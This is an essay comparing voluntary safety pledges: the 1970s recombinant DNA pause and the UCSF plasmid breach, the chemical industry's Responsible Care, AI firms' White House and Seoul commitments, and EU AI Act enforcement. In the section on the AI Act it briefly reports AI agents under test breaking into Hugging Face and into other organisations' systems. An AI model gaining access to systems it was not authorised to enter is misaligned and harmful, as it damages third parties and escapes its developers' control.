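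Scientists apparently observed the pause. Many protested against it, yet the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed". Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper commissioned by a federal ethics commission, likewise reports no known violation during the voluntary phase. These accounts are limited evidence of compliance because nobody was inspecting laboratories. A breach would have become known only if a colleague disclosed it or the scientist published the result. Three years later, a breach of the formal guidelines stayed out of the press for months.

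### The uncertified plasmid in San Francisco

In early 1977 several laboratories were racing to clone the insulin gene, that is, to copy it inside bacteria. The group at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) wanted to use a new plasmid called pBR322, which two researchers there had designed. Under the guidelines, the NIH committee could approve a plasmid, but nobody could use it until the agency's director had certified it.

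| Date in 1977 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-January | The NIH committee provisionally approves pBR322 but asks for more safety data; UCSF starts using it |
| 4 February | Members of the laboratory learn that the director has not certified it |
| 2 March | Axel Ullrich confirms that he has cloned the rat insulin gene |
| 19 March | By the laboratory's account, Ullrich destroys the bacteria |
| 18 April | NIH certifies a different plasmid, pMB9 |
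| 23 May | UCSF announces the cloning at a press conference |
| 7 July | NIH certifies pBR322 |
| 30 September | *Science* reports the breach |

The breach began as a misunderstanding. Ullrich heard about the committee's approval third-hand, by telephone. He had been in the United States for only six months and apparently did not know that approval was different from certification. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, made the same mistake with the gene for rat growth hormone. The researchers claimed that they had destroyed their material as soon as they realised their error, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977). The university and NIH both investigated but took no further action.

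A different account emerged years later from the university's lawsuit against the drug company Eli Lilly over a patent on the insulin gene. In a 1995 decision that Cook-Deegan reprints in part, a federal district court found that the researchers had knowingly violated the guidelines by continuing after 4 February. William Rutter and Howard Goodman, who headed the laboratories, had sent each other registered letters on 22 and 25 March saying they had chosen to keep the cloned DNA. They testified that they had in fact destroyed it, but the judge did not believe them.

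The court also found that the group's published results came from pBR322, although the paper named pMB9. Walter Gilbert matched the DNA fragments in the UCSF notebooks with those in the paper. He had led a rival team at Harvard, so he was not a neutral witness, but Ullrich himself agreed that one of the matches was very unlikely to be a coincidence.

The university appealed, and in 1997 the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, reversed the ruling that this conduct made the patent unenforceable. It held that neither breaking the guidelines nor naming the wrong plasmid would have mattered to a patent examiner. The judges accepted that pBR322 "appears to have been used" and did not clear the researchers. The university still lost the patent claims at issue, because the court upheld a separate ruling that they were invalid for not describing the genes well enough.

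The experiment seems to have harmed no one. Data from May 1977 showed that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest systems available. The reporting was a more serious failure. Rutter called NIH's deputy director, DeWitt Stetten, in March, and later testified that he had meant "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". The chairman of the university's biosafety committee heard rumours from a technician in May. The NIH official in charge of the guidelines apparently learned of the breach only in September, from a reporter's call.

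Ullrich could reasonably blame confusion for what he did in January, but his superiors had no such excuse for staying silent after February, because the guidelines required a written report. By Rutter's account, he and Stetten decided together against a formal disclosure, so Stetten would share the blame. Congress was then debating whether scientists could police themselves, and Cook-Deegan thinks that news of the breach that spring might have led to a stricter law.

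NIH withheld no money from the UCSF laboratory, but it treated other researchers more harshly. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without the required approval. He lost several grants, resigned as head of his department and for three years had to attach the investigators' report to his grant applications. NIH also suspended the recombinant DNA grants of Charles Thomas at Harvard for five months over missing paperwork, although it eventually found that his laboratory had followed the rules.

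### Firms that took no federal money

NIH could enforce its recombinant DNA guidelines by withholding grants, but this gave it no leverage over companies that had no NIH grants. In its announcement, NIH said only that it expected other laboratories to adopt the guidelines. Congress considered 16 bills to regulate recombinant DNA research in the late 1970s, some of which would have covered industry, but passed none. Some states and cities made their own rules.

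Even so, many companies submitted their plans to the NIH committee voluntarily, and Cook-Deegan reports that privately funded researchers generally followed the guidelines. They had good reasons to, since a scandal could have revived the bills in Congress, and a company that hoped to sell a new drug would need the trust of other federal regulators. However, the companies that submitted plans are the ones most likely to have complied. Firms that ignored the guidelines had no duty to tell anyone, so nobody knows how many there were.

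The guidelines also lagged behind industry's plans. Irving Johnson of Eli Lilly recalled that work on human insulin, the first commercial health product made with recombinant DNA, began before there were federal guidelines for large-scale production. The Asilomar conference had identified large volumes as riskier, but the early rules dealt mostly with university research.

### What members of Responsible Care promised

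In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, and the disaster damaged the reputation of them all. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

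The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade group, launched Responsible Care in October 1989. Its roughly 180 member companies had to adopt the programme to stay in the association. They accepted ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, accidents, workers' health, transport, customers' handling of products, and emergency planning with the plants' neighbours.

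The codes required companies to have certain procedures but not to achieve particular results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how much. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Companies also assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to check. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but by the time of the study it had never done so, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". One reason it held back was competition law, which often limits how far competitors may punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

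The American nuclear power industry had a stricter system. Its association inspected plants and twice gave its assessment to the government regulator, which ordered one plant to shut down. Responsible Care had neither inspections nor a regulator ready to act on the findings.

### How members compared with other companies

Scholars disagreed about whether a programme like this could work. Some expected meetings between chief executives to embarrass the worst performers and spread better techniques and values. Others expected two problems familiar from insurance: companies with poor records might join to hide them (adverse selection), and members might stop trying once they had the label (moral hazard). King and Lenox compare membership to a smoke screen, because it makes careful and careless companies look alike. After an accident, a company could also cite its membership in court as evidence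 that it had followed accepted practice.

To test these predictions, they compared the plants of members and non-members from 1987 to 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of toxic chemical releases reported by plants, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then compared each plant's releases with the amount predicted for a plant of its size and type of business. On this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members, and they found no sign that joining had sped up members' improvement.

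One weakness of the comparison is that companies chose whether to join. A large, well-known firm such as DuPont had more to gain from repairing the industry's reputation than a small, little-known supplier. If such firms had already made the cheapest improvements before 1989, they would have progressed slowly afterwards whether or not they joined. The programme might then look ineffective only because its members had less left to fix.

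Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate the effect of Responsible Care membership on pollution from firms' reasons for joining in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Because a firm joins the programme as a whole, they used the characteristics of its other plants to predict each plant's membership. Those characteristics should influence the firm's decision to join without directly affecting pollution at that plant.

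"Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution? Responsible Care in the Chemical Industry" found that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, relative to a statistically equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so members' pollution did not necessarily rise in absolute terms. The gap equals nearly four years of that decline.

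This estimate is the better evidence that unverified membership can shelter poor performers, but it assumes that a problem at one plant affects pollution at another only through Responsible Care. Nobody can fully test that assumption, and plants in the same firm share managers, budgets and lawyers, so problems could spread in other ways. The estimate also cannot show what the managers intended. Some may have used the label to deflect criticism, while others may have believed that better paperwork was making their plants cleaner.

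The same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), estimating that membership in Responsible Care reduced a plant's likelihood of an accident by 69%. The two findings are compatible. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, kills its workers and attracts press coverage, so managers have strong reasons to take safety advice seriously even if nobody checks. Routine emissions cost the company little and mostly harm people outside the plant. Responsible Care seems to have helped companies do what was already in their interest, but done little to make them bear costs for others.

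### What outside certification changed

By October 2002 the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, was changing the programme. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Terry Yosie of the Council, responding to Lenox's research, said a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes and a new security programme required third-party verification. The Council later required members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. Basta, writing in the trade press, called it "remarkable" that the programme had developed into one with mandatory compliance and audits.

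King believes his work with Lenox contributed to the reform. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report that credited their research with a direct role. He adds that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and that they rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members.

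Certification made it harder for a chief executive to sign a false report, because the company now had to show an outsider that its procedures existed and that its staff used them. But the auditors certified only the management system, so a plant with excellent emissions records, a trained emissions manager and an annual target could still pollute more than its neighbour. In the invented case, an auditor could also certify that Lumen had a procedure for testing its models without judging whether the tests were any good.

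A fall in members' pollution after the reform would not by itself show that certification worked. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the whole industry had been getting cleaner over time, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. A fair test would therefore compare members with similar companies outside the programme, before and after the change. It would also follow companies that left, because if the worst polluters resigned to avoid the auditors, the members' average would improve without any plant becoming cleaner.

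The American reforms did not apply everywhere. Responsible Care is an international programme run by national associations, and its rigour varies. According to *Voluntary Codes*, a Canadian book on private regulation, companies in many countries can belong to the chemical industry's association without joining Responsible Care.

### Why the biologists' promise held better

The biologists' record looks better partly because people have judged it by an easier standard. The evidence that biologists observed the 1974 pause is that nobody has reported a breach. By that standard, Responsible Care would also have looked successful in 2000, since the association had never expelled a member for breaking its rules. The chemical companies looked worse once economists compared thousands of plants, and nobody has examined the laboratories of 1974 and 1975 as closely.

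Even allowing for that, the biologists probably did keep their promise better than the chemical companies did. One likely reason is that only a few laboratories could do the deferred experiments in 1974. Their leaders knew each other, so anyone who cheated risked losing the good opinion of the people who reviewed their papers and grant applications. In a large industry, each company can hope that others will improve the industry's reputation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which weakens any one firm's incentive to prevent the failure.

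But a small community did not prevent the UCSF breach. It happened at one of the field's leading centres, where Boyer, a signatory of the Berg letter, ran the laboratory that designed the plasmid. The group was racing rivals at Harvard and elsewhere for the insulin gene, which seems to have increased the temptation to cut corners. The chemical association was not especially large either, with about 180 members.

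Funding is another possible explanation, since most of the biologists depended on NIH grants and Responsible Care had no comparable funder. Cline's punishment shows how much a funder can do, but scientists paused the experiments in July 1974, almost two years before the guidelines attached any condition to their grants. Many private firms later followed those guidelines too, although they had no grants to lose. The firms may have been responding to the threat of legislation, but the chemical industry also faced that threat after Bhopal, and it had much less effect on the industry's pollution.

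The biologists also had to wait only about seven months, and they knew that a meeting would review the pause. Chemical companies, by contrast, made an open-ended promise and could, in their association's words, "move at the pace that's right for them". A short wait is easier to accept, especially when everyone else is waiting too. Yet the UCSF researchers broke the rules over a delay of less than six months, because even a few weeks mattered in a close race. Conversely, scientists mostly followed the NIH guidelines for years. The guidelines had no end date, but NIH revised them repeatedly and relaxed them as the feared hazards failed to appear.

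The Berg letter was also more specific than Responsible Care. It named experiments that scientists should not do, so a biologist who did one could hardly claim to have complied. Companies in Responsible Care committed to continuous improvement, which almost any company could claim. The biologists also had a personal interest in caution, since they and their students would have been the first exposed to a dangerous microbe. Even a clear rule depends on honest reporting. The guidelines prohibited using pBR322 before July 1977, but readers of the UCSF group's paper could not tell that the group had done so, because the paper named a different plasmid.

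## AI companies' pledges of 2023 and 2024

The leading AI companies made public safety promises to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Like the chemical companies in Responsible Care, they mostly committed to broad good practices and judged their own progress. The Seoul promises had a deadline, though, so outsiders could at least see which companies missed it.

### The eight White House commitments

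Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The first version of the pledges appeared in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies committed to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous behaviour, and to sharing information about risks with governments and each other. They also committed to protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to rewarding outsiders who reported flaws. The other four commitments were to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what models can and cannot do, study harms such as bias, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate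 change.

The companies intend the commitments to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The Biden administration called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. When the second group joined, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a bridge to government action.

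It is hard to tell when that clause has been met, because it does not specify which country's regulations count, whether they must cover all eight subjects, or who decides. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. If the order replaced the promise on red-teaming, nothing in the text revives that promise after the revocation. The more natural reading seems to be that the clause requires lasting rules on most of the eight subjects, which the order never provided.

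California and the European Union have since passed laws on some of the same subjects. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI has described how it manages the risks defined in California's AI act, and that it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. A company could reasonably argue that these rules have superseded its promises on testing and security, but it could hardly argue this about the promise to help citizens understand AI.

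The July text also limited its promises about particular models to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" meant July 2023, every leading model soon qualified. If the frontier moved with each release, the promises did not cover the world's second-best model. The second group's text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best.

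### Who can demand an answer

The Biden administration obtained the commitments, but the companies did not formally make them to the administration. The text does not name a recipient or an official to whom a company must report. A treaty would have bound the United States and its partners regardless of who governed, just as Syria's obligations continued after Assad fell. These commitments stayed in place after January 2025 only in the sense that nobody withdrew them.

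The pledges were most plausibly made to the public, since the companies accepted a duty to "earn the people's trust". But the text gives members of the public no right to an explanation. A customer or investor who relied on a promise might have a claim under ordinary consumer or securities law, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI tests a related question about public promises.

In early March 2025, the Midas Project, a watchdog, noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from its website. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, the company apparently gave no notice, and it left up some other Biden-era promises about sexual images. Co-founder Jack Clark then said Anthropic still intended to honour the removed commitments, as reported in People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle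 AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

Clark's statement means Anthropic did not withdraw, but the public learned this only because a private group was watching the page and asked about it. A state that wants to escape a signed treaty has to make its intention clear, whereas Anthropic could have let its promise lapse without telling anyone.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a test of accountability with three conditions. Others must be able to observe the conduct, a competent body must be able to demand a justification, and that body must be able to impose consequences. The White House commitments partly meet the first condition because they include public reports, but they provide no body that could demand a justification or impose consequences.

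### How researchers scored sixteen companies

No official was checking whether companies kept their White House commitments, so four researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford tried to check using public documents. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own publications showed it had met. Leaks, press reports and anything published after 31 December 2024 did not count.

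Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. They blamed much of the disagreement on the vagueness of the commitments. It is hard to say, for instance, how much a company must do to "advance privacy".

Companies earned 53% of the points on average. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83%), and Apple came last with four (13%). Apple had joined only five months before the cut-off, while the others had joined at least 15 months before it.

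| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Identifying AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

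The paper gives two average scores on model weights because it scores Palantir differently in two places. The summary counts Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, for an average of 17%. The detailed tables give Palantir full marks because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models and so had no such weights to protect. This raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. The overall average rounds to 53% either way. Under both scorings, most of the companies had published nothing that showed how they protected their weights.

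One of the three indicators for model weights concerns insiders, such as an employee who copies a model and sells it. The companies had promised "a robust insider threat detection program" as good as the one protecting their most valuable trade secrets. To earn the point, a company had to show that it ran such a programme for its models or AI services.

Anthropic got the point because its safety policy mentioned an insider risk programme as part of its security standard. OpenAI got zero because the researchers found no evidence of one. Salesforce sells insider threat detection to its customers, but it also got zero because it did not clearly say it used this on its own AI systems. Palantir got the point by default. The other twelve companies scored zero.

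The point was worth a third of a company's score on model weights and about 3% of its total. Anthropic earned it by stating that a programme existed. Nobody outside the company tested whether the programme was robust, or compared it with how Anthropic guarded its other secrets.

### What a zero does and does not prove

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate evidence. OpenAI may have had an excellent insider-threat programme and not disclosed it, since a published description could help a thief. Except for public reporting, the companies had promised to take these measures but not to publish proof. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that most companies could disclose more without weakening their security.

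Public reporting is different because the commitment was to publish. A company broke that commitment if it released a significant new model within the agreed scope without the promised report. The scores are still only a rough guide, because the researchers scored one flagship model per company, whether or not it was within that scope. For Microsoft they chose Phi-4, a small model that was almost certainly not more powerful than the industry frontier.

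The scores could also be too generous. Seven of Palantir's 14 points were for duties that the researchers thought did not apply to it. Anthropic received four points for identifying AI-generated audio and images, which its models did not produce. The researchers also gave credit for a useful step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

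Some companies had published claims that they had kept their promises, and the researchers rejected several of these claims. Meta said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information. The researchers had already credited that material as public reporting, and thought that sharing information should mean giving governments or competitors something the public did not have.

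The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other companies. This does not necessarily contradict the research on Responsible Care, whose members polluted more than similar plants outside it. Economists measured the pollution that chemical plants reported, while the AI companies earned points for what they had written about their practices. Chemical companies in Responsible Care would probably have done well on such a test too. The study cannot show that the White House commitments changed anything, because it has no record of what the companies would have done without them.

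These results describe the companies as they were at the end of 2024, when OpenAI's flagship was o1 and Anthropic's was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both companies have since released much more powerful models and rewritten their safety policies, so the rankings should not be used to judge them now. Rost's more recent comparison does not replace them because it rates six forms of AI governance, including voluntary commitments by AI developers, rather than individual companies. Rost describes these commitments as the form with the weakest institutional design, but also as the one that actually governs the most capable systems.

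### The safety frameworks promised at Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies agreed to them, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Samsung, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu. At an earlier summit at Bletchley Park in England, four developers had agreed to let governments test models before release. Six months later, three of them had still not allowed Britain's AI Safety Institute to do so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

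This time each company had to produce a document by a certain date. It would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of a database of AI policy documents. Under it, a company's framework had to:

- set thresholds at which the risks from a model would become intolerable unless the company reduced them;
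- explain how the company would keep risks below those thresholds;
- describe what it would do if a model reached one.

The companies also promised, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. However, each company set its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", so a company could make the promise easier to keep by setting them high.

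Some companies met the deadline, several of them only days before the summit. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, later counted twelve companies with published policies. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Naver and G42. At least one of the twelve, Magic, was not among the original sixteen, so at least five of those sixteen must have missed the deadline.

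The Midas Project (2025) compared the companies' frameworks with the Seoul text and announced a week after the summit that most of the signatories had not met every component. It named Mistral AI, Meta and xAI. Meta had published a framework that the Midas Project considered incomplete. xAI had published a draft that applied only to future models, and it did not release a final version until August.

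The promise to publish a framework by February 2025 was still more useful than most of those made at the White House, because anyone could check whether the framework existed without access to the company's records. To check the pledge not to deploy a dangerous model, an outsider would need the company's test results, and the company could withhold some details to protect commercial secrets. It was supposed to share those details with "trusted actors", such as its home government, but only as appropriate.

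### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the question of how quickly a company had to report. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it outperformed its competitors, but did not publish a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Within days, Google opened the model to users of its free app.

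Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, said in early April that Google had already tested the model for safety. She explained that the release was experimental and that a model card would follow when the model was ready for general use. Google published a short card on 16 April and a much fuller one on 28 April, more than a month after the release. The fuller version mentioned outside testers without naming them.

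In an August open letter organised by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, and to name the bodies that had tested it. Google replied that it was fulfilling the commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the Safety Institute). It also confirmed that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's release.

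Google has a fair defence based on the wording of the Seoul text. It calls for risk assessment before deployment, which Google said it had done. The text allows companies to consider outside tests "as appropriate", so it did not oblige Google to give the British government early access. It calls for public reporting but sets no deadline.

The critics have the better argument about what the reporting was for. People need to know about a model's dangers when they start using it, and a report published a month later can't help them decide whether to use it. The text also makes no exception for experimental releases. An exception might make sense for a trial with a few hundred testers, but not for a free app with a worldwide audience. The company also said little about its outside testers, although signatories had promised to explain how external actors take part in assessing risks.

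Google seems to have kept most of its promise as worded, but to have delayed the report past the time when it was most useful. The British government had helped announce the commitments, but they gave neither it nor anyone else the authority to settle the argument. The parliamentarians could only publish their letter and wait for Google's answer.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would pause training until the safeguards caught up. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies, and the Seoul summit made such policies an expectation for the whole industry.

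Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies on safety goals the company sets for itself and regular reports about the risks of its models.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. If it alone kept such a commitment, it would fall behind other developers while doing little to reduce the overall risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. The developers that pushed ahead might also be the less careful ones. Anthropic added that the science of testing had not produced the clear thresholds the company had hoped for, and that a single company could not provide some of the strongest safeguards without help from governments.

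The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, sees a vicious cycle in this reasoning, in which looser commitments speed up AI development and faster development gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments again. Chris Painter of METR worried instead that, without a fixed point at which a company must stop, danger could increase gradually without ever causing alarm.

There is some evidence for a cycle in which one company's retreat from its safety commitments leads another to retreat. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's 2024 policy contained a similar reservation. But this doesn't prove that one company's retreat caused another's, because the companies were all under the same commercial pressure.

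Whether Anthropic was entitled to rewrite its promise depends partly on to whom it was made. If someone promises to repay a friend's loan, only the friend can cancel the debt. Anthropic's pledge had no recipient who could release the company from it or refuse to. The policy had also allowed revision from the start, with the board's approval, so anyone who read it carefully knew that Anthropic could change it.

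The Seoul commitments complicate this defence. Anthropic, like the other signatories, had promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. Carrying on because competitors are close behind is hard to reconcile with that promise. However, the text allows the companies' approaches to "evolve in the future" if they publish their reasons, and this applies to the paragraph containing the promise not to deploy. Anthropic did publish its reasons, so it seems to have complied, but only because the text lets a signatory revise its most important promise.

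The critics' best argument is that a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic gave up its promise largely because pausing would be expensive. For more than two years, the company could use the stricter promise to recruit people who cared about safety and to tell lawmakers that responsible developers were already restraining themselves. It did not have to give back anything it had gained this way when it changed the policy.

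Anthropic's conduct compares well with that of some others in this history. It openly announced that it was abandoning a rule, as Eisenhower did when he let the American nuclear test moratorium expire. A company that secretly ignored its pledge would have been harder to criticise and more dangerous. The argument that a lone pause achieves little also has some merit. The Western and Soviet pause in nuclear testing, which lasted about 34 months, depended on each side believing that the other had stopped too.

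That argument supports a promise to pause if competitors also pause, which other companies could match. Anthropic's new condition instead depends on the size of the company's lead, which Anthropic judges itself, mostly from information that outsiders do not have. A company in a close race will rarely feel that its lead is large enough.

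## AI laws whose duties begin before their enforcement

From 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act imposed legal duties of safety and disclosure on any company that released a new general-purpose AI model in the European Union. For the first year, nobody could fine a company for ignoring those duties. In July 2026, near the end of that year, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three other organisations' systems during tests.

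### What companies owed in the first year

A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots. The European Union's *Article 113*, the Act's timetable clause, applied the chapter on these models from 2 August 2025 "with the exception of Article 101", which contains the fines. Other parts of the Act follow different timetables:

| Rules for | Duties apply from | Fines possible from |
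|---|---|---|
| New general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring and policing | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

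Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most advanced models, which could cause harm on a large scale. They must test these models, including by attacking them, and assess and reduce the risks. They must secure the models and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers.

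During the first year, the AI Office could ask companies for a good deal but had very little power to compel them. Article 53 already obliged companies to hand over their technical documentation on request. Articles 91 to 93, which give the Commission powers to demand other information, examine a model and order changes, applied only from August 2026. Earlier that year Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that information requests and model access "will become mandatory" in August, as reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

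In the meantime, the AI Office received information from companies and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these talks the office's "first tool of choice" and says they would continue after August 2026.

According to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (2025), the Commission also expected a panel of independent scientific experts to alert the AI Office to dangerous models during the year without full powers. But the panel had only "recently held its first meeting" when that year ended, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), so it can have done little in that time.

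### What signing the Code of Practice gained

In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that explains in more detail how companies can meet their duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) names Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral AI among the first signatories. By February 2026 there were 29 signatories, including Anthropic, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026).

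Meta refused to sign the code, claiming that it restricts innovation. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies still had to meet all the Act's duties that applied to their models, and xAI had to show in some other way that it met those on transparency and copyright.

The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance until European technical standards are ready. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act* adds that they face less paperwork and have more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take a signatory's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, but signing the code does not prove that a company kept those commitments.

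The AI Office initially did not treat signatories as in breach if they had not carried out every commitment on the first day, according to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real GPAI Deadline*. This leniency was sensible because companies had only a few weeks between the code's publication and the start of their duties. It also gave companies a reason to sign, since a signatory that had done half the work could expect more patience than a non-signatory that had done the same.

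A company can break a commitment under the voluntary code without breaking the Act, because the code is only one way to comply. It can also break both. The leniency toward companies that broke only the code did not necessarily extend to those that also broke the Act.

### Whether the Commission can fine earlier conduct

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for infringing the Act intentionally or negligently. It does not specify whether these fines can cover infringements from before 2 August 2026.

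One argument for fining companies over breaches in the year before enforcement began is that the duties were already law. Article 101 of the AI Act refers to infringements without giving a date, and companies had been able to read it since 2024. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows a fine within five years of the conduct and makes no exception for that first year. If the Commission can never punish a breach from that year, a company could have saved money by ignoring the law until August 2026.

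However, the legislature expressly kept Article 101 from applying in the first year. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when someone committed an offence, and EU courts have applied the ban on retroactive punishment to competition fines. On this view, the penalty that applied in June 2026 was zero. The five-year limit does not resolve this objection, because a time limit only determines when the Commission is too late to use a power, not whether it had that power in the first place.

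The second reading seems stronger for conduct that had ended by 2 August 2026. A signatory could add that it had relied on the AI Office's leniency, since EU law protects legitimate expectations, as Opel found when it challenged the duty on its gearboxes. The Commission could reply that a supervisor's leniency does not suspend the law. No court has yet ruled on these arguments.

Many breaches would not have ended by then, however. A company that still had no copyright policy on 3 August 2026 was breaking the Act when the Commission could fine it. Under the procedural rules, the five-year limitation period for a continuing breach starts only when the breach stops. It is less clear whether a company that fails to report an incident breaches its duty once, when the report is due, or continuously until it reports.

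The Commission can also ask about a company's conduct in the first year without punishing that conduct. If a company sends a false answer in November 2026 about an attack in July, the answer is a new offence and Article 101 plainly applies. The Commission can also order a company to fix a weakness that an earlier incident revealed, because such an order prevents future harm rather than punishing past conduct.

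### The first requests for information

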